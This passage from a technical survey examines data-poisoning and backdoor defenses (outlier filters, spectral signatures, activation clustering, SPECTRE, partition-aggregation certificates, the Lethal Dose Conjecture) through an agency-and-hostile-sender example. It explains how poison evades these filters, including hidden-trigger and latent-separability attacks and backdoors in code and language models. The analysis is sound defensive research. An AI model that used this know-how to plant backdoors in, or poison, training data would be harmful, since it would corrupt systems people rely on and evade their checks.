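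The successful attack on MNIST-1-7 put nearly all the poisoned examples in one place. This pulled the estimated centroid of one class towards them and rotated the line between the two centroids, along which the slab rule measures distance. The slab rule then accepted poisoned examples far beyond the centroid of the opposite class, and the sphere rule alone was too loose to stop them.

The poison was still a minority of its class. Steinhardt and colleagues measure poison relative to the clean data, so 30% means 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. If the clean examples are split evenly between two classes and all the poison carries one label, the poison makes up 30 of that class's 80 examples, or 37.5%. With no more than 5% poison, or about 9% of the class by the same calculation, they could still certify both datasets even with estimated centroids.

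The two defenders had the same images, rules and amount of poison. They differed only in the source of their centroids, and the oracle's came from outside the data under suspicion. Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could deploy the oracle. They use it to test defenses at the design stage, reasoning that a defense that fails even with perfect centroids is unlikely to work in practice.

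On IMDB, a set of 25,000 reviews to be classified as favourable or unfavourable, adding only 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though every poisoned review had to pass the oracle's filter. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the use of 89,527 distinct words as features, most of them irrelevant to the verdict. Each irrelevant word gives the attacker another way to change the poisoned reviews while staying within the filter's limits. Intercepted messages probably resemble these reviews more than handwritten digits, so an agency that somehow learned a sender's true average style might still not be safe, and would do better to use a short list of relevant features.

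### Passing several filters at once

A single attack can evade several filters. Koh and colleagues designed attacks to pass five: the sphere, slab, loss and neighbour-distance rules, and one that flags examples outside the main directions in which the data vary. They then ran each filter separately. With 3% poison, the error of a spam detector rose from 3% to 24%, and the error on IMDB from 12% to 29%, whichever filter the defender chose.

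Poisoned examples placed close together tend to pass the neighbour and loss filters, because they have near neighbours and the model is more likely to fit a group than a lone example. Clustering works less well against the centroid rules because 3% poison hardly moves a centroid, so the attacker also had to choose examples within the region those rules allow. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) traces these failures to the filters' shared assumption that poison lies far from clean data.

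An outsider needs a lot of calculation to meet both conditions, but the hostile sender meets them by keeping to a routine. Its staged messages resemble one another, and they fall inside the permitted region because the agency draws that region around their average.

### What recent filters assume about the poisoned share

Older filters often required the defender to specify how much poison to look for. Several recent ones don't, but they still rely on an assumption about the amount of poison or require trusted examples.

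In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) filter collections of paired images and text. They reason that a small set of poisoned pairs can influence a model amid a "much larger clean corpus" only if the pairs reinforce one another, so they look for signs of reinforcement, such as the same phrase attached to unrelated pictures. Across 19 test configurations, the filter removed on average 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. It missed poison in some attacks designed against it, and it discarded clean examples from collections that contained no poison. When a single author writes a whole class, we should expect repeated phrases whether or not that author is poisoning the data.

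*Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) describes outlier removal that needs no clean reference set, on the grounds that poisoned examples lie farther out than clean ones within the attacked class. By the calculation above, this holds only until poison makes up about half of the class, or less if the poison is tightly grouped.

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the poison is a tiny part of the whole dataset, and in its backdoor tests the poison made up 10% of one class. Its filter compares each image with 22 that an expert has checked: two clean images from each of ten classes and two known to be poisoned. In tests without a trigger on the same ten-class collection, the filter found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average while discarding at most 2% of the data. The paper also cites earlier work in which five defenses that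 rely on clean examples all collapsed when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned. Reference messages picked from the hostile sender's own traffic would be no safer than the held-back test messages.

The strongest recent results come from *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), whose filter needs more outside knowledge, in the form of trusted examples of every class, 30 by default. The filter tries to reconstruct each suspect image as a blend of trusted images from the same class, then checks whether the parts it can't reconstruct all shift in the same direction. *SCR* tested clean-label attacks at class shares of 10% and 50%, but some of its other tests used higher shares. One test mislabelled 2,500 images, 5% of a collection of 50,000, into a single class with 500 images of its own. This gave a class share of about 83%, and the filter found 99.4% of the poisoned images.

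A filter can therefore work well even when more than half of a class is poisoned, if it has trusted examples to compare with. But this filter also wrongly flagged 0.52% of all the clean images in the collection, or about 250. If these were all in the attacked class, as they should be under this method, the filter discarded half of that class's honest examples.

SCR also assumes that most classes are clean. It picks which classes to inspect by comparing the shift in each class with the median across all classes, and Yang and colleagues allow for only one attacked class. When they left out this comparison, the filter flagged between 47% and 63% of clean images. The assumption suits an agency with one hostile sender among 100. It would fail if most of the 100 senders belonged to the same organisation and had the same orders about what to write, because the median class would then be a staged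 one.

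## Spectral signatures and clustering in learned features

An agency that has no trusted examples can look for poison in a neural network's internal representation instead of in the raw data. The network passes its input through layers that each turn one list of numbers into another, and the last layer picks a label. Engineers call the list from a later layer a learned representation, or the example's feature vector. SKYNET's analysts chose their features by hand, but a network learns its own during training. Training magnifies whatever helps to tell the labels apart.

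Training amplifies a backdoor trigger because the trigger strongly predicts the label. If every picture with a certain coloured pixel is labelled "bird", that pixel alone is enough to predict the label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that poisoned examples should therefore be separable from clean ones in the learned representation, even if they are not in the raw data. Their filter, based on this idea, failed on raw pixels but worked on many of the later layers.

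### How the spectral filter works

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take one class and record the feature vector of every example in it.
3. Centre the vectors by subtracting the class average from each.
4. Find the direction in which the centred vectors vary most. Mathematically, this is the top singular vector of the matrix that has one centred vector in each row.
5. Score each example by its squared projection, which is its squared distance from the class average along that direction.
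6. Discard the highest-scoring 1.5·*s* of the class, where *s* is the largest class share the defender expects to be poisoned.
7. Do the same for every other class, then retrain the network from scratch on what is left.

In a class of 1,000 messages with an expected poisoned share of 5%, the filter discards 75 messages to catch 50. Since the defender does not know which class contains the poison, the filter discards 75 messages from each of the 100 senders.

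Tran and colleagues give a condition under which the scores separate the two groups. Let *d* be the distance between the average honest vector and the average poisoned one, and let *σ*² be an upper limit on the variance within either group, in any direction. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) Their lemma requires *s* to be below one half and

*d*² ≥ 6*σ*²/*s*

Fewer than a fraction *s* of the honest examples then score above some cut-off, and fewer than a fraction *s* of the poisoned ones score below it. With *σ* = 1 and *s* = 0.05, *d*² must be at least 120, so the two averages must be at least about 11 apart. At *s* = 0.01 the minimum distance rises to about 24.5, because a smaller poisoned group has less effect on the direction of greatest variation.

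The lemma is slightly too strong when the staged share of a class is close to one half. Suppose a class has 450 staged messages, all at 3.7 on some scale, and 550 honest ones, half at −1 and half at +1. The honest variance is 1 and *d*² is 13.7, just above the required 13.3. The class average is about 1.67. The staged messages are 2.03 from that average and the honest messages at −1 are 2.67 from it, so any cut-off that catches the staged messages also discards half of the honest ones. When the staged share is 5%, the required distance is large enough to rule this out.

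Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They took 250 or 500 images from one class, marked each with a coloured pixel or a small shape, and labelled them as another class, so that poison made up only 4.8% or 9.1% of that class. In one run, 250 marked aeroplanes labelled "bird" led the network to classify 74% of marked aeroplanes as birds. The filter missed 57 of the 250, but the retrained network made the mistake only 2% of the time, against 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. In nearly all the other runs, the filter missed ten or fewer. It also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class to make the clean images more varied.

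### What happens as the poisoned share grows

The filter depends on the poison adding variance along the line between the two averages. As with the centroid filter, the honest average lies *sd* from the class average and the poisoned average lies (1 − *s*)*d* from it. Weighting the squares of these distances by the size of each group gives the added variance:

(1 − *s*)(*sd*)² + *s*((1 − *s*)*d*)² = *s*(1 − *s*)*d*²

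This is zero when there is no poison, peaks at *d*²/4 when *s* is one half, and falls to zero when the whole class is poisoned. The table uses *d*² = 120 and a class of 1,000, ignores variation within each group, and assumes the defender knows *s*.

| Class share (*s*) | Added variance | Honest score | Poisoned score | Discarded | Left to train on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7 | 0.3 | 108.3 | 75 | 925 honest |
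| 40% | 28.8 | 19.2 | 43.2 | 600 | 400 honest |
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 30 | 750 | 250, honest or poisoned |
| 60% | 28.8 | 43.2 | 19.2 | 900 | 100 poisoned |
| 67% | 26.7 | 53.3 | 13.3 | 1,000 | nothing |
| 95% | 5.7 | 108.3 | 0.3 | 1,000 | nothing |
| 100% | 0 | none | 0 | 1,000 | nothing |

The added variance is the same when 95% of the class is staged as when 5% is, so the filter finds the planted direction equally well. But at 95%, the honest messages have the high scores. When the staged share *s* is between one half and two thirds, the filter discards every honest message and keeps some of the staged ones. From two thirds upwards, 1.5·*s* is at least 1, so the filter discards the whole class.

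A defender who expects 5% poison when the true share is 95% would discard 75 messages: all 50 honest ones and 25 staged ones. The network would then train only on the remaining 925 staged messages.

When the hostile sender has staged all 1,000 messages, the class contains no second group to detect. The direction of greatest variation then reflects only differences among the staged messages, so the spectral filter, like the centroid filter, can only discard unusual ones. A single plain message among 999 staged ones would add only 0.12 to the variance along its own direction. That is probably too little to determine which direction the spectral filter uses, so it may miss the message that the centroid filter would delete first.

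Pooling all 100 senders' messages would make the hostile sender a 1% minority again. But each honest sender would also be a 1% minority with its own habits, so the filter would have no basis for singling out the hostile one.

### Taking the smaller cluster

Activation clustering divides each class into two groups and then tests whether one of them is poisoned. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, took feature vectors from the last hidden layer, compressed each to ten numbers, and ran *k*-means, a standard clustering algorithm, with *k* = 2. With 10%, 15% or 33% of each class poisoned, the method separated poisoned from honest handwritten digits almost perfectly. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) describes the same procedure for models that process computer programs.

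The algorithm always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so Chen and colleagues needed a way to tell whether one was poison. One option is to compare the clusters' sizes. Clean classes split roughly in half, or 70/30 at worst, while a class with 15% poison split 85/15. Another is to measure how well the clusters separate and, if the separation is clear, treat the smaller one as poison, "assuming that the adversary cannot poison more than half of the data".

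Both rules fail when a hostile sender stages most of its messages. When 90% of the class is staged, the smaller cluster holds the 100 honest messages, and the defender deletes them. At 50%, the two clusters are the same size, as in a clean class. At 100%, the algorithm can only split the staged messages among themselves, and the class will pass as clean if they vary in an ordinary way.

Chen and colleagues preferred a third rule, which ignores cluster size. The defender removes a cluster, trains a new model without it, and uses that model to classify the removed examples. If the model gives most of them their original label, the cluster is probably clean. If it assigns more of them to another class than to their original one, they are probably mislabelled examples from that other class. The rule worked in all their experiments, where the poison consisted of mislabelled examples such as stop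 signs labelled as speed limits.

A staged message is correctly labeled, so the test has no other true class to detect. Suppose 900 messages are staged and 100 are plain. A model trained without the plain messages will probably attribute them to other senders, which makes them look like poison. A model trained without the staged messages may well misattribute those too. The rule could therefore flag both clusters as poison, and it gives no reason to keep the plain one.

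Reading the clusters would not resolve this either. Chen and colleagues tested this on film reviews by adding the signature "travelerthehorse" to favourable ones and labelling them unfavourable. Word lists for the two clusters exposed the signature, and anyone who read a few of the reviews could see that the labels were wrong. An analyst reading the hostile sender's clusters would find a night-time style and a daytime style, both correctly labelled, with no sign of which one the sender was faking.

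### Estimating the clean data first

The spectral filter can miss poison even when the poisoned share is small. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) repeated the CIFAR-10 test with trucks marked with a single pixel and labelled "deer". With 500 poisoned images, the filter cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 0.4%. With 250, the rate barely changed, from 89% to 88%. With 125, it rose from 63% to 83%, because the filter had removed honest images and left the poison in place.

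Hayase and colleagues explain that clean images often vary a great deal in directions unrelated to the attack, so the direction of greatest variation is one of these and the poison lies along a direction with less variation. Their defense, SPECTRE, first uses robust statistics to estimate the clean data's average and covariance, which describes how much the data vary in each direction and which features vary together. It then rescales the data so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction, a step known as whitening. This makes even a small displacement stand out in a direction that originally had little variation. The final score combines an example's distance along the most prominent directions with its overall distance from the centre.

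In the same test, SPECTRE cut the success rate to 0.1% or less at all three amounts of poison. It also worked against an attacker who divided the poisoned images into three groups, marked each group with a different pixel, and used all three pixels together after the model was deployed. With 500 poisoned images, that attack succeeded 97% of the time after the spectral filter and never after SPECTRE.

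SPECTRE depends on a clean majority more directly than the spectral filter does, because it starts by estimating what clean data look like. If 90% of a class is staged, the robust estimate describes the staged messages, and whitening makes the honest ones stand out more sharply. The defense then removes 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned examples, which is again the whole class when the expected share is two thirds. If the whole class is staged, the defense estimates the staged style, perhaps very accurately.

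The guarantee for the robust estimate also requires a number of examples that grows with the square of the number of features. The network had 4,096 features and only 5,000 clean images per class, so Hayase and colleagues had to compress the data first. No fixed amount of compression worked in every test, so they chose the amount automatically, based on the strength of the resulting scores. An agency with 1,000 messages per sender would have to compress its data further.

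### Attacks that beat these defenses from a minority

Poison does not have to form a visible group in the learned representation. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) altered photographs very slightly. Each photograph still looked like a correctly labelled member of its class, but its feature vector moved close to that of a picture from another class with the trigger pasted on. The trigger never appeared in the training data. When Saha and colleagues pasted it onto new pictures from that other class, the poisoned model classified 44% of them correctly, compared with 99% for a model trained on clean data.

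They then tried the spectral filter and specified which class it should examine. The class held 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, and the filter removed 135. In eight of ten experiments, each with a different pair of classes, it removed none of the poisoned images. In the other two it removed 55 and 8 of them. Deleting 135 images at random would have removed about 15 poisoned images each time, so on average the filter did worse than chance. The poisoned images evidently lay near the middle of the class along the direction that the filter examined.

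Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed attacks to keep poisoned images from forming a separate group in feature space. They planted some images with the trigger and a wrong label, and others with the trigger and the correct label. The network could no longer rely on the trigger alone and had to combine it with the rest of the picture, which brought the poisoned feature vectors closer to the honest ones. They also used faint or partial triggers during training, varied them between images, and used the full-strength trigger only after training.

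They tested two versions on CIFAR-10, each with 150 mislabelled images, about 3% of the attacked class. The spectral filter removed 13% of these in one version and 10% in the other. Activation clustering removed none in either. SPECTRE, which had removed at least 96% of the poison in six older attacks, removed 7% and 0%. After filtering with SPECTRE and retraining, the attacks still worked 69% and 95% of the time. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) also reports that SPECTRE was at most 50% accurate in every test on one image collection, although the experimenters had specified which class to search.

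The attacks by Qi and colleagues stay hidden only when they use few poisoned images. With 1,000 mislabelled images, the concealment began to fail because the network learned a strong signal for the trigger despite the precautions. An outsider therefore has to keep the amount of poison small, a limit that does not apply to a sender who writes the whole class.

### Code models and federated learning

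More recent tests show how much the spectral filter depends on its settings. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) trained models to write short descriptions of Python functions. The poisoned examples taught the models to describe any function containing the trigger as loading safely from disk. The triggers were either a fixed piece of code, code that varied according to a grammar, or variable names adapted to each function. Without a defense, all three types succeeded every time, even with 1% of the training data poisoned.

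The usual settings for code use the ten most prominent directions instead of one, and remove 1.5 times the poisoned share. At 1% poison these settings stopped every attack on the main models. At higher shares they often failed, and Le and colleagues searched 28 combinations of settings for a better one:

| Trigger | Poisoned share of the training data | Attack success, usual settings | Attack success, best settings found |
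|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Varied by a grammar | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Varied by a grammar | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adapted to each function | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted to each function | 10% | 39% | 14% |

The filter did worse against more poison, even though a larger share of poison adds more variance up to one half, because an attack's success depends on how much poison the filter leaves behind. Catching 90% of the poison in a dataset that is 10% poisoned leaves a share of about 1%, which was enough for every undefended attack to succeed. Le and colleagues found that the purity of the remaining data predicted the outcome much better than the fraction of poison caught.

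Le and colleagues could identify the best settings by testing for triggers they had planted, which a defender can't do. No single combination worked in every case. At 1% poison, using ten or more directions held the attack's average success rate to 11%, compared with 98% for three or fewer. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better. The right choice therefore depends on the poisoned share, which the defender doesn't know. Heavy poisoning inflates the model's score on test data that contain the same poison, so Le and colleagues suggest estimating the share by comparing that score with published benchmarks, but no such benchmarks exist for one sender's private messages.

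They also tried Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer language model for programming, with 1% poison. Better settings cut the grammar-based trigger's success rate from 100% to 50% and the adapted trigger's from 25% to 12.5%, but the fixed trigger still worked every time.

*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) applies the smaller-cluster rule to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. Software on each participant's machine flags examples with high spectral scores, along with the smaller of two clusters in every class, and trains a generator to imitate them. After training, a central server uses the imitations to make the shared model unlearn the trigger. With 20% to 40% of participants malicious, the method reduced the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 98% to 4%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 82% to 78%.

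Wehbi and colleagues assume that most participants are honest, but that does not guarantee an honest majority within each class on a malicious participant's machine. Each malicious participant poisoned 30% of its data. Suppose one had 1,000 images spread evenly over ten classes and gave all 300 poisoned images a single label. That class would then hold 300 poisoned images and 100 honest ones, a class share of 75%, and the smaller cluster would be the honest one. (The actual data were spread unevenly, so the shares would have varied.)

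The defense still worked, but it is unclear how much the clustering contributed. Wehbi and colleagues judged the defense by the finished model's behaviour. Even when they switched off either the clustering or the spectral scores, the attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. During the unlearning stage, the server also trained the model on 500 clean images with correct labels, which may partly explain the low success rate.

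## Partition aggregation and other certificates that count poisoned examples

The agency could limit how much any one message can affect an answer, rather than look for poisoned messages. It would train many models on separate pieces of the data and have them vote. Each message is in only one piece, so it can change only one vote, and a wide margin proves that a handful of poisoned messages did not decide the result. This proof is called a certificate, and it holds whatever the poisoned messages look like.

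### How the vote works

The standard version comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*:

1. Compute a hash of every training example, which is a number that depends only on that example. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values.
2. Divide the hash by *k* and use the remainder to assign the example to one of *k* partitions.
3. Train a separate model on each partition, with the order of examples and the random seed fixed, so that the same partition always produces the same model.
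4. Run all *k* models on a new input and return the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, return the one with the lower number.

The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the agency assigned messages to partitions in order of arrival, one extra message at the start would move all the others into different partitions and could change every model.

Write *v*(A) for the number of votes for the winning label A, and *v*(B) for the votes for another label B. Let *t*(B) be 1 if B would win a tie against A, and 0 otherwise. The certificate is half the margin over the closest rival, rounded down:

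*ρ* = ⌊(*v*(A) − max over B of [*v*(B) + *t*(B)]) / 2⌋

No set of *ρ* insertions or deletions in the training data can change the answer. Each insertion or deletion affects one partition, so *ρ* of them change at most *ρ* votes. At worst, each changed vote moves from A to B and narrows the gap by two, so the gap narrows by at most 2*ρ*. By the formula, 2*ρ* is no more than *v*(A) − *v*(B) − *t*(B), so A still wins, either outright or on a tie-break.

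Suppose 50 models classify a message. Thirty vote for sender 7, twelve vote for sender 42, and the other eight votes are scattered. The certificate is (30 − 12)/2 = 9. If nine votes switch from sender 7 to sender 42, each sender has 21, and sender 7 wins the tie because it has the lower number. If the twelve votes had gone to sender 3, who would win a tie, the certificate would be (30 − 13)/2 = 8.5, which rounds down to 8.

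The proof assumes that one bad example in a partition gives the attacker complete control of that partition's model. It also counts an altered example as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may hash to a different partition. A certificate of 9 therefore covers nine forged messages added to the data, but only four altered ones.

### Certificates and class size

No certificate can exceed *k*/2, which requires a unanimous vote. More partitions raise this ceiling but leave each model with less to learn from. These are the largest numbers of changes that Levine and Feizi could cover for at least half of the test images:

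| Collection | Training images per class | Partitions | Changes covered | Changes as a percentage of class size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 5,000 | 50 | 9 | 0.18% |
| German traffic signs | about 900 | 50 | 20 | 2.2% |

Digits are easy enough to classify that 3,000 models, each trained on about 20 images and right only half the time, voted correctly on 93% of test images. The photographs in CIFAR-10 are harder to classify. Individual models were right 56% of the time with 50 partitions and 23% with 1,000, and the vote of those 1,000 models was right on less than half of the test images.

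In finite aggregation, a later method from Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), the defender cuts the data into *k* × *d* small parts, trains *k* × *d* models, and gives each part to *d* of them. An example still affects only a fraction 1/*k* of the votes. But the defender can look up which models a poisoned example would reach, and any of these that already vote for the runner-up cannot narrow the margin further. The proportion of test images certified rose by three to five percentage points at best. On CIFAR-10, the proportion certified against ten changes to the training data rose from 46% to 50%, but training took 32 times as much computation.

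Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, used the votes for labels that had no chance of winning by adding a second round, in which every model chose between the top two labels according to the scores it had given them. When they also averaged 32 networks in each partition, they certified 52% of CIFAR-10 test images against 18 changes, twice the original figure. They certified 58% of traffic signs against 20 changes and 45% of digits against 500. Eighteen changes are still only 0.36% of a CIFAR-10 class.

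The best recent result relative to class size comes from language models. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, trained models to choose which of 150 software tools to call. They divided 50,000 examples, about 333 per tool, into 500 partitions of 100. The median certificate was 249 changes, one below the maximum. This covers changes equal to 75% of an average tool's examples if the adversary only adds or deletes examples, and 37% if it alters them.

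But a partition of 100 examples has fewer examples than there are tools, so the models can't have learned most of the tools from their own partitions. They started from a pretrained language model that already chose the right tool 40% of the time, which presumably explains much of their agreement. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, and the median certificate measures how stable all the answers were, including the wrong ones.

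Harder tasks allow far fewer partitions. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, estimate how many partitions a dataset can support by dividing its size by the number of examples a model needs to learn the task. On a reduced-resolution ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of about 1,280 images each, they used between 3 and 16 partitions. With 16 partitions, a certificate can cover at most 8 changes, or 0.6% of a class.

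Linked records, such as lists of who telephoned whom, are even harder to certify. In tests reported in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), scarce data limited the number of partitions to around ten when an attacker could alter both labels and links. Plain partitioning then gave almost no useful guarantee against even one change. The SKYNET analysts would have had a similar problem, because seven known couriers allow at most seven partitions with one courier in each. A unanimous vote would then have given a certificate of 3, enough to cover one altered record.

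Voting often works better in practice than its certificates guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker also tested it against an attack that altered 10% of a human preference dataset to make a model mention a chosen name, such as Tesla. With 20 partitions, no certificate could cover more than ten changes. In the hardest case, the attack still succeeded only 6% of the time against the vote, compared with 49% against a single model. But the poison was a minority of the data, and the altered examples competed with honest ones on the same subjects.

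### Random samples instead of partitions

In bagging, the defender trains each model on a random sample of the data, called a bag. If the adversary wrote a fraction *p* of the data, a bag of *b* examples (drawn with replacement) contains no poison with probability (1 − *p*)^*b*. Even if all the models agree, a certificate holds only if more than half of the possible bags contain no poison, because the adversary might control any model whose bag contains some.

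A defender who uses bagging can't train a model on every possible bag, so they estimate the vote from a sample and accept a small chance that the certificate is wrong. In the finite aggregation paper's comparison on CIFAR-10, partitioning certified more than 46% of test images against ten changes with no risk of error, while bagging certified less than 40% with an error rate of 0.1%.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, added random noise to the sampled examples to mask small alterations. Their largest certificates covered 3.5% of the training set in a two-digit version of MNIST, or about 7% of one digit's images. But they assumed that the attacker could alter each image only slightly. On the full ten digits, doubling the permitted alteration left almost no advantage over bagging without noise. An agency can't rely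 on such a limit when a sender can write whatever it likes.

### Why a whole class is out of reach

Suppose the hostile sender staged *n* messages in place of the *n* honest ones they would have written during collection. Turning the honest dataset into the agency's dataset takes *n* deletions and *n* insertions, or 2*n* changes. A certificate can't exceed *k*/2, so covering the whole class would require *k* to be at least 4*n*. In the running example, that means 4,000 partitions, and each model would have to learn to tell 100 senders apart from only 25 messages. The figures in the table are for a unanimous vote.

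| Partitions (*k*) | Messages per partition | Average per sender | Largest certificate | Staged messages it covers | Class share (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,000 | 20 | 25 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 250 | 400 | 4 | 125 | 62 | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 500 | 250 | 25% |
| 4,000 | 25 | 0.25 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

The last row is unattainable for an ordinary classifier. One sender's 1,000 messages can reach at most 1,000 of the 4,000 partitions. The other 3,000 models are trained without that sender's label, so they can't vote for it. An answer that names any one sender therefore gets at most 1,000 votes and a certificate of at most 500, however many partitions the agency makes. Even with a method that doesn't use voting, no certificate for that answer can reach 1,000, because if all 1,000 messages were deleted, no model trained on the rest could name the sender.

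The refinements don't help here. Under finite aggregation, let *M* be the winner's lead over the runner-up as a fraction of all votes. One poisoned example can reduce that lead by (1 + *M*)/*k* on average over the small parts, and an attacker will choose parts where the reduction is at least that large. The certificate is therefore at most *kM*/(1 + *M*), which is again *k*/2 when the vote is unanimous. The run-off has about the same upper limit, because its final round is an ordinary two-way vote among *k* models.

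Bagging has an equivalent limit. Rose and Oprea count a replaced example as one change, which is more generous. But for most bags to miss a sender who wrote 1% of the data, each can hold at most 68 messages, fewer than one per sender. The models would be safe from the hostile sender because most of them had never read a message from it. (Partitioning by source or date would confine the sender to fewer partitions, but the agency would need reliable information about where or when each message originated.)

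### Large certificates for wrong answers

Ghitu and Wicker point out that voting certificates do not require the collected data to be clean. If the agency's files contain nine forged messages, a certificate of 9 proves that the models would have given the same answer without them, even if the agency doesn't know which messages are forged or that any are.

The hostile sender's honest dataset is 2,000 changes away, far outside any certificate the agency could obtain. Suppose the sender staged all its messages by sending them at night with a stock greeting, and the agency made 50 partitions. The hash doesn't depend on authorship, so each partition receives about 20 of the staged messages. After collection ends, the sender returns to its plain daytime style, which happens to resemble that of sender 42. All 50 models wrongly attribute the next message to sender 42. The vote is 50 to 0, and the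 certificate is 24 because a lower-numbered sender would win a tie at 25 votes each. This is the highest certificate that 50 models can give an answer naming sender 42.

The certificate is valid because no set of 24 insertions or deletions would have changed the answer. It proves that the answer is stable given the data the agency collected, and a consistent deception produces very stable answers. Voting cancels out mistakes that differ between partitions, but here every model makes the same mistake. The earlier message from sender 7, an honest person with variable habits, had a certificate of only 9, so an analyst who used certificates to decide which answers to trust would put more trust in the answer produced by the deception.

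Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the proportion of test examples that the models classify correctly with a large enough certificate. Certified accuracy would probably also be high on staged messages held back for testing.

Wang and Feizi note that voting protects against backdoors only if the trigger would fail on models trained without any poison. The tennis ball that Khaddaj and colleagues pasted into pictures does not meet this condition, because it works on models trained on untouched data. A picture of something else with a tennis ball pasted on could therefore be labeled "tennis ball" with a large certificate.

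### Certificates against changed labels

Much larger certificates are possible if the adversary can change labels but not content. Levine and Feizi designed a second version of their method for this case. Its models can learn general features from all the images without their labels, and then need only a few labels each. An image also stays in the same partition when its label changes, so a changed label counts as one change instead of two. For at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images, this version covered 392 changed labels, while the first version covered 9 changes of the general kind.

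In a simpler test with only ones and sevens, they sorted 13,007 images into two clusters without looking at the labels, then let the labels vote on which cluster was which digit. Every correct answer was safe against 5,952 changed labels, which is 46% of the total and close to the roughly 6,500 images in an average class. The certificate stops just short of half of all the labels, where the adversary would win the vote. It could get that far only because the adversary had no influence over the images.

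In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption that one changed label gives the attacker control of a partition. They calculated how many changed labels each model could withstand, then found the fewest changes that would overturn the vote. The calculation is exact only for idealised networks of infinite width. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, ten partitions gave a median certificate of 219 changed labels, and 1,000 partitions gave 173. Both figures are below the 392 that Levine and Feizi reached with other models, but the drop shows that dividing the data further can weaken a robust model's guarantee. Without partitioning, Mohgaonkar and colleagues could still certify some CIFAR-10 images against 1,000 changed labels, a fifth of the size of a class.

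Instead of using voting, a defender can calculate how much any permitted poisoning could change the model during training. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) applies this approach to a model that recognises an eye condition in retinal scans. Once the attacker could mislabel 20% of the images of that condition in each training batch, the guaranteed accuracy was no better than that of the model before this training. The guaranteed accuracy fell faster when the attacker could also alter the images.

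None of these label certificates helps against the hostile sender, whose messages all carry the right name. No labels are changed, so even the smallest certificate applies, but the models can still be wrong about everything the sender writes later. The certificates do cover an agency's own mistakes, such as filing some of the hostile sender's messages under an innocent person's name.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

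Certificates show what particular defenses can guarantee, while *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit for all defenses. For a given input, let *q* be the smallest number of clean examples from which any learning method can classify it reliably. The conjecture holds that, with a training set of *N* examples, no defense can tolerate more than about *N*/*q* poisoned ones, up to an unspecified constant factor. Under the conjecture, an adversary with that budget can reduce the chance of a correct answer to that of a random guess. This adversary is assumed to know what clean data look like and to be able to both insert and delete examples.

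The reasoning is that if one example in *q* is poisoned, a sample just large enough to learn from will contain one poisoned example on average. Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture in three settings. The easiest setting assumes that the learner can sort inputs perfectly into groups and only has to match labels to groups. With 100 equally common labels, learning the matches takes on the order of 100 examples, so the lethal dose is on the order of one hundredth of the data. In the running example this is about 1,000 messages, or one class. Even perfect separation of the 100 writing styles would not guarantee that a model could withstand the poisoning of a whole class.

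In the hardest setting, inputs have nothing in common and the learner must memorise each one, so the lethal dose is roughly the number of copies of a single input. In the third setting, which lies between these, each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points, and the lethal dose shrinks as the input becomes harder to assign to one of its two nearest classes. It would therefore take fewer poisoned examples to make the learner confuse two senders with similar habits than two with very different ones.

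Wang and colleagues also proved a more general result that matches the two-worlds argument. Let *δ* be the total variation distance between the data produced by two possible worlds. A learner needs on the order of 1/*δ* clean examples to tell the worlds apart, and an adversary can make one look like the other by poisoning an average of *δN* examples. The hostile sender writes 1% of the data, so if its staged and plain styles never overlap, *δ* is 0.01. The learner then needs on the order of 100 clean examples, and the adversary can hide the difference by poisoning an average of 1,000, the same figures as before.

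According to *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), the conjecture overestimates the power of attackers who want to cause mistakes on all inputs. It considers one input at a time, and the poison that causes a mistake on one input may not cause a mistake on another. This limitation matters less for the hostile sender, who needs mistakes only on its own messages and can cause many of them with the same staged habits.

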